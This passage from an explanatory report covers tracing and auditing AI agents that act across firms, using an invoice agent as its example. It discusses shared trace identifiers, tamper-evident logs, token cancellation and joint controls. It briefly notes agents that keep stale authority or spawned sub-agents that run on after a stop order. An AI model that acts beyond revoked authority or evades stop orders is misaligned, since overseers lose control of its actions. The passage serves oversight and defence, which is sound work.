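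Suppose that svc-invoice also serves the wholesaler's stock and web-shop software. Together these programs make 40,000 calls a day to the accounting system, evenly spread. The vendor's log shows that the agent sent a request at 10:02:14. The two firms' clocks may differ by five seconds either way, so the matching entry in the accounting log could be anywhere in a ten-second window:

40,000 calls × 10 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 4.6 calls

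If all the calls came in an eight-hour working day, the window would contain about 14. With a trace identifier, only one entry matches.

An investigator can often narrow the choice without an identifier, since probably only one of those calls changed the timber merchant's bank details. But several programs may read the same supplier's record within seconds of each other, and an agent may resend a request that seems to have failed. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system for recording what agents do on a computer, relies on exact shared identifiers where they exist and treats other matches as weaker evidence.

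The vendor's software would create the identifier when the agent opens the email, then send it with every model call and tool call. If the model provider and the accounting system also log it, the wholesaler can find the whole sequence by searching for that identifier. If the accounting system discards it, the wholesaler has to match the records by comparing times.

The identifier is only a label, so a thief with the agent's token can leave it out or copy an old one. But a request whose identifier doesn't appear in the vendor's log for that time is suspicious, and software can check for this.

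A complete trace can also fail to show whether an action was authorized. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that the record of a call does not necessarily identify who delegated the task or what they allowed. The trace might show that the invoice agent changed the bank details, but not whether the bookkeeper had approved the change. The vendor should therefore also record an approval number.

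### What firms have standardized by late 2026

W3C Trace Context, an established web standard, already defines a format for the identifier. Its "traceparent" field contains a 32-character code for the whole task and a 16-character code for the current step.

Tool calls now have a standard place for the trace identifier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used way of connecting AI models to tools. Its specification of 28 July 2026 fixes the names of the fields that carry the identifier, according to AAIF, the foundation that hosts the protocol. Several toolkits were already passing the identifier informally. The MCP project's proposal explains that traces would break if some developers added a prefix to the field name "traceparent" and others didn't.

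Firms do not have to send an identifier. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, notes that the two ends of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) connection produce separate traces unless developers link them. MCP's Ruby toolkit passes the identifier fields through unchanged but leaves the tracing to the developer (Model Context Protocol, *Server Context*).

Passing the identifier can be a problem even inside one system. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five cooperating agents that each write their own log. The agents do not yet pass the identifier to each other, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow a request.

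Log formats are less settled than identifiers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools accept, is developing common names for model calls, tool calls and other steps of an agent's work. As of 21 August 2026, these names were still marked "Development" and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says older tools should keep sending the old names by default, so old and new names can be in use at the same time. An alert that looks for only the old or only the new names could miss some of the agent's actions without producing an error.

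Companies are adopting the formats anyway. Anthropic announced on 14 October that developers could receive OpenTelemetry traces from its platform (*Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform*, 2026). The feature is in public beta. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for the company's own agents, which includes every message, model call and action in a session.

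These features make matching possible, but they don't show how many firms pass identifiers to one another. Anthropic's traces, like its other exports, go to the account holder, so the wholesaler gets them only if the vendor forwards them.

### Logs that reveal later changes

After a costly mistake, the wholesaler may worry that the vendor has edited its log. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing even one character of an entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one.

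Suppose the vendor sends the wholesaler its latest fingerprint every hour. On Friday, a vendor employee edits Tuesday's 10:02 entry to hide a miscopied account number. When the wholesaler recalculates the fingerprints, the result for 11:00 on Tuesday no longer matches the one it received that day. If the vendor had kept all the fingerprints to itself, it could have hidden the edit by recalculating the whole series. Even with hourly fingerprints, the vendor could have changed the entry undetected before 11:00, so sending them more often gives better protection.

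An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter or delete old ones. The wholesaler still has to trust whoever controls the log's storage, unless it also receives fingerprints or a copy.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each firm also digitally sign the records of its own agents. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. They note that a signature proves only that the firm committed itself to the record, not that the action happened. The signature is still useful in a dispute, because the vendor cannot later deny having supplied the record.

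None of these methods can show that an entry was complete or true when the software wrote it. If Microsoft had protected Copilot's audit log with fingerprints, every fingerprint would have matched even though the file names were missing. A firm can also leave an action out of its log. The best check is the other firm's record. If the accounting system shows 412 changes by the invoice agent in March and the vendor's signed log shows 411, trace identifiers can show which one is missing.

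### Telling another firm to cancel access

A vendor that discovers its agent's token has been stolen can shut down its own software, but the thief can still use the token until the host platform cancels it. OAuth, the system that Drift used, has a standard request that an application can send to ask the issuer to cancel a token. This works well if the vendor still knows which tokens it holds and the host platform supports the request.

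For other warnings, firms can use the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation. One firm sends another a message naming an account and an event, such as a changed credential or an ended session. The message is signed because a false cancellation could stop a client's business. The firms must first set up the connection and agree on how to name each agent. The receiving firm decides how to respond, so the contract should specify when it must cancel access.

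For the invoice agent, the process could work as follows:

1. At 11:00, the vendor discovers the theft and sends a signed message to the accounting platform and the wholesaler.
2. The platform checks the signature, then cancels both the access token and the refresh token.
3. The platform confirms the cancellation and reports when the token was last used.
4. If no confirmation arrives by 11:05, the vendor phones the platform, and the wholesaler disables the agent's account itself.

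Some systems don't check whether the issuer has cancelled a token, so they accept it until it expires. Tokens that last only ten minutes limit the damage, even if a cancellation notice gets lost.

The agent's own software must also respond to cancellations. In the hypothetical purchasing example it didn't, and the agent kept its old $20,000 limit. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority before every important action. They also warn that an agent may have started others that can keep running after it stops. A stop order should reach all of them, and each should have a time limit in case the order doesn't reach it.

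A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, instead has agents carry signed tokens that include a spending limit for the whole chain of delegation. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), these tokens don't keep a running balance, and a separate system has to enforce the limit. The purchasing agent's owner would therefore still need a way to cancel the $20,000 token and issue one for $10,000.

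### Controls for agents of several organizations

Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments that one organization controls, deployments that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no common rules. For shared deployments, they separate what each firm can do alone from what the firms must agree on or build together. The table lists some examples.

| Problem | What one firm can do | What the firms need to do together |
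|---|---|---|
| Nobody can connect the records | Log every action under the agent's own identity | Share a system of identities and a tamper-evident log |
| An agent makes a deal its owner did not want | Require a person's approval for large or irreversible deals | Have both agents confirm the terms; allow time to cancel |
| Confidential data reaches another firm | Filter outgoing text; keep each partner's data separate | Map the data flows; plan a joint response to leaks |
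| Harm appears only across many firms | Little | Report incidents to each other; monitor combined data |
| Agents work well separately but fail together | Test against simulated partners | Test the real agents together |

The invoice agent deals mostly with ordinary software, but several of these controls suit it. Time to cancel is probably the most valuable of them. If new bank details took effect only the next day, the wholesaler would not pay the new account at 16:00 and could phone the timber merchant in the morning.

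The firms also need to agree on what the terms in their records mean. "Approved" in the vendor's log might mean that the agent's automatic checks passed, while the wholesaler takes it to mean that the bookkeeper agreed. A shared log format doesn't solve this, because the firms can still define the same field differently.

The report recommends these controls but doesn't measure how much harm they prevent. Some also depend on institutions that don't exist yet. Reid and colleagues write that no organization has clearly taken responsibility for making different vendors' identity systems compatible. A client with one vendor can avoid this problem by agreeing on a list of names, but that won't work for a marketplace with thousands of agents.

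### Cost, confidentiality and reluctance to share

Tracing the invoice agent would cost little, since it would produce only 10,000 records a month if the agent handles 400 invoices and each takes 25 recorded steps. But recording three steps for each of the shared account's 40,000 daily calls would produce 3.6 million in a 30-day month. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose agent tracing follows the OpenTelemetry conventions, counts every recorded step as a billable event, including some that its agent dashboard doesn't display.

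Firms often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample of one in a hundred is fine for finding slow software, but it has a 99% chance of omitting the trace for a disputed invoice. The wholesaler's contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the trace of every task that changes a record.

The model provider does the work of tracing an unknown agent, while the victim gets most of the benefit. Searching for an exact code in a three-minute window takes little compute, but searching for traits means running a classifier on every active session. A provider might reasonably charge for tracing or limit the number of requests.

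Traces can also expose confidential information. *Traccia* (2026), a monitoring system based on OpenTelemetry, can use standard patterns to find and mask personal data before the traces leave a firm. This may work for email addresses, but it could miss a sentence about a supplier's illness. It could also hide the account number that an investigator needs to compare. Both firms could replace the number with the same secret code, so that they can check whether two entries match without showing the number to the monitoring company.

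The identifier should reveal nothing about the client. OpenTelemetry lets software send extra labels, called "baggage", along with the trace code to every later service that handles the task (OpenTelemetry, *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation*, 2026). A vendor that puts the wholesaler's name in the baggage may disclose it to every tool the agent calls.

Firms may still refuse to share records because the records could show they were at fault. Reid and colleagues expect firms to keep many agent failures out of public databases to protect their reputations, and recommend making incident reports compulsory among firms that share a system. They also cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The wholesaler and its vendor could similarly limit routine exchanges to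 identifiers, times and fingerprints, and hand over the text behind an entry only when the two logs don't match or somebody reports an incident.
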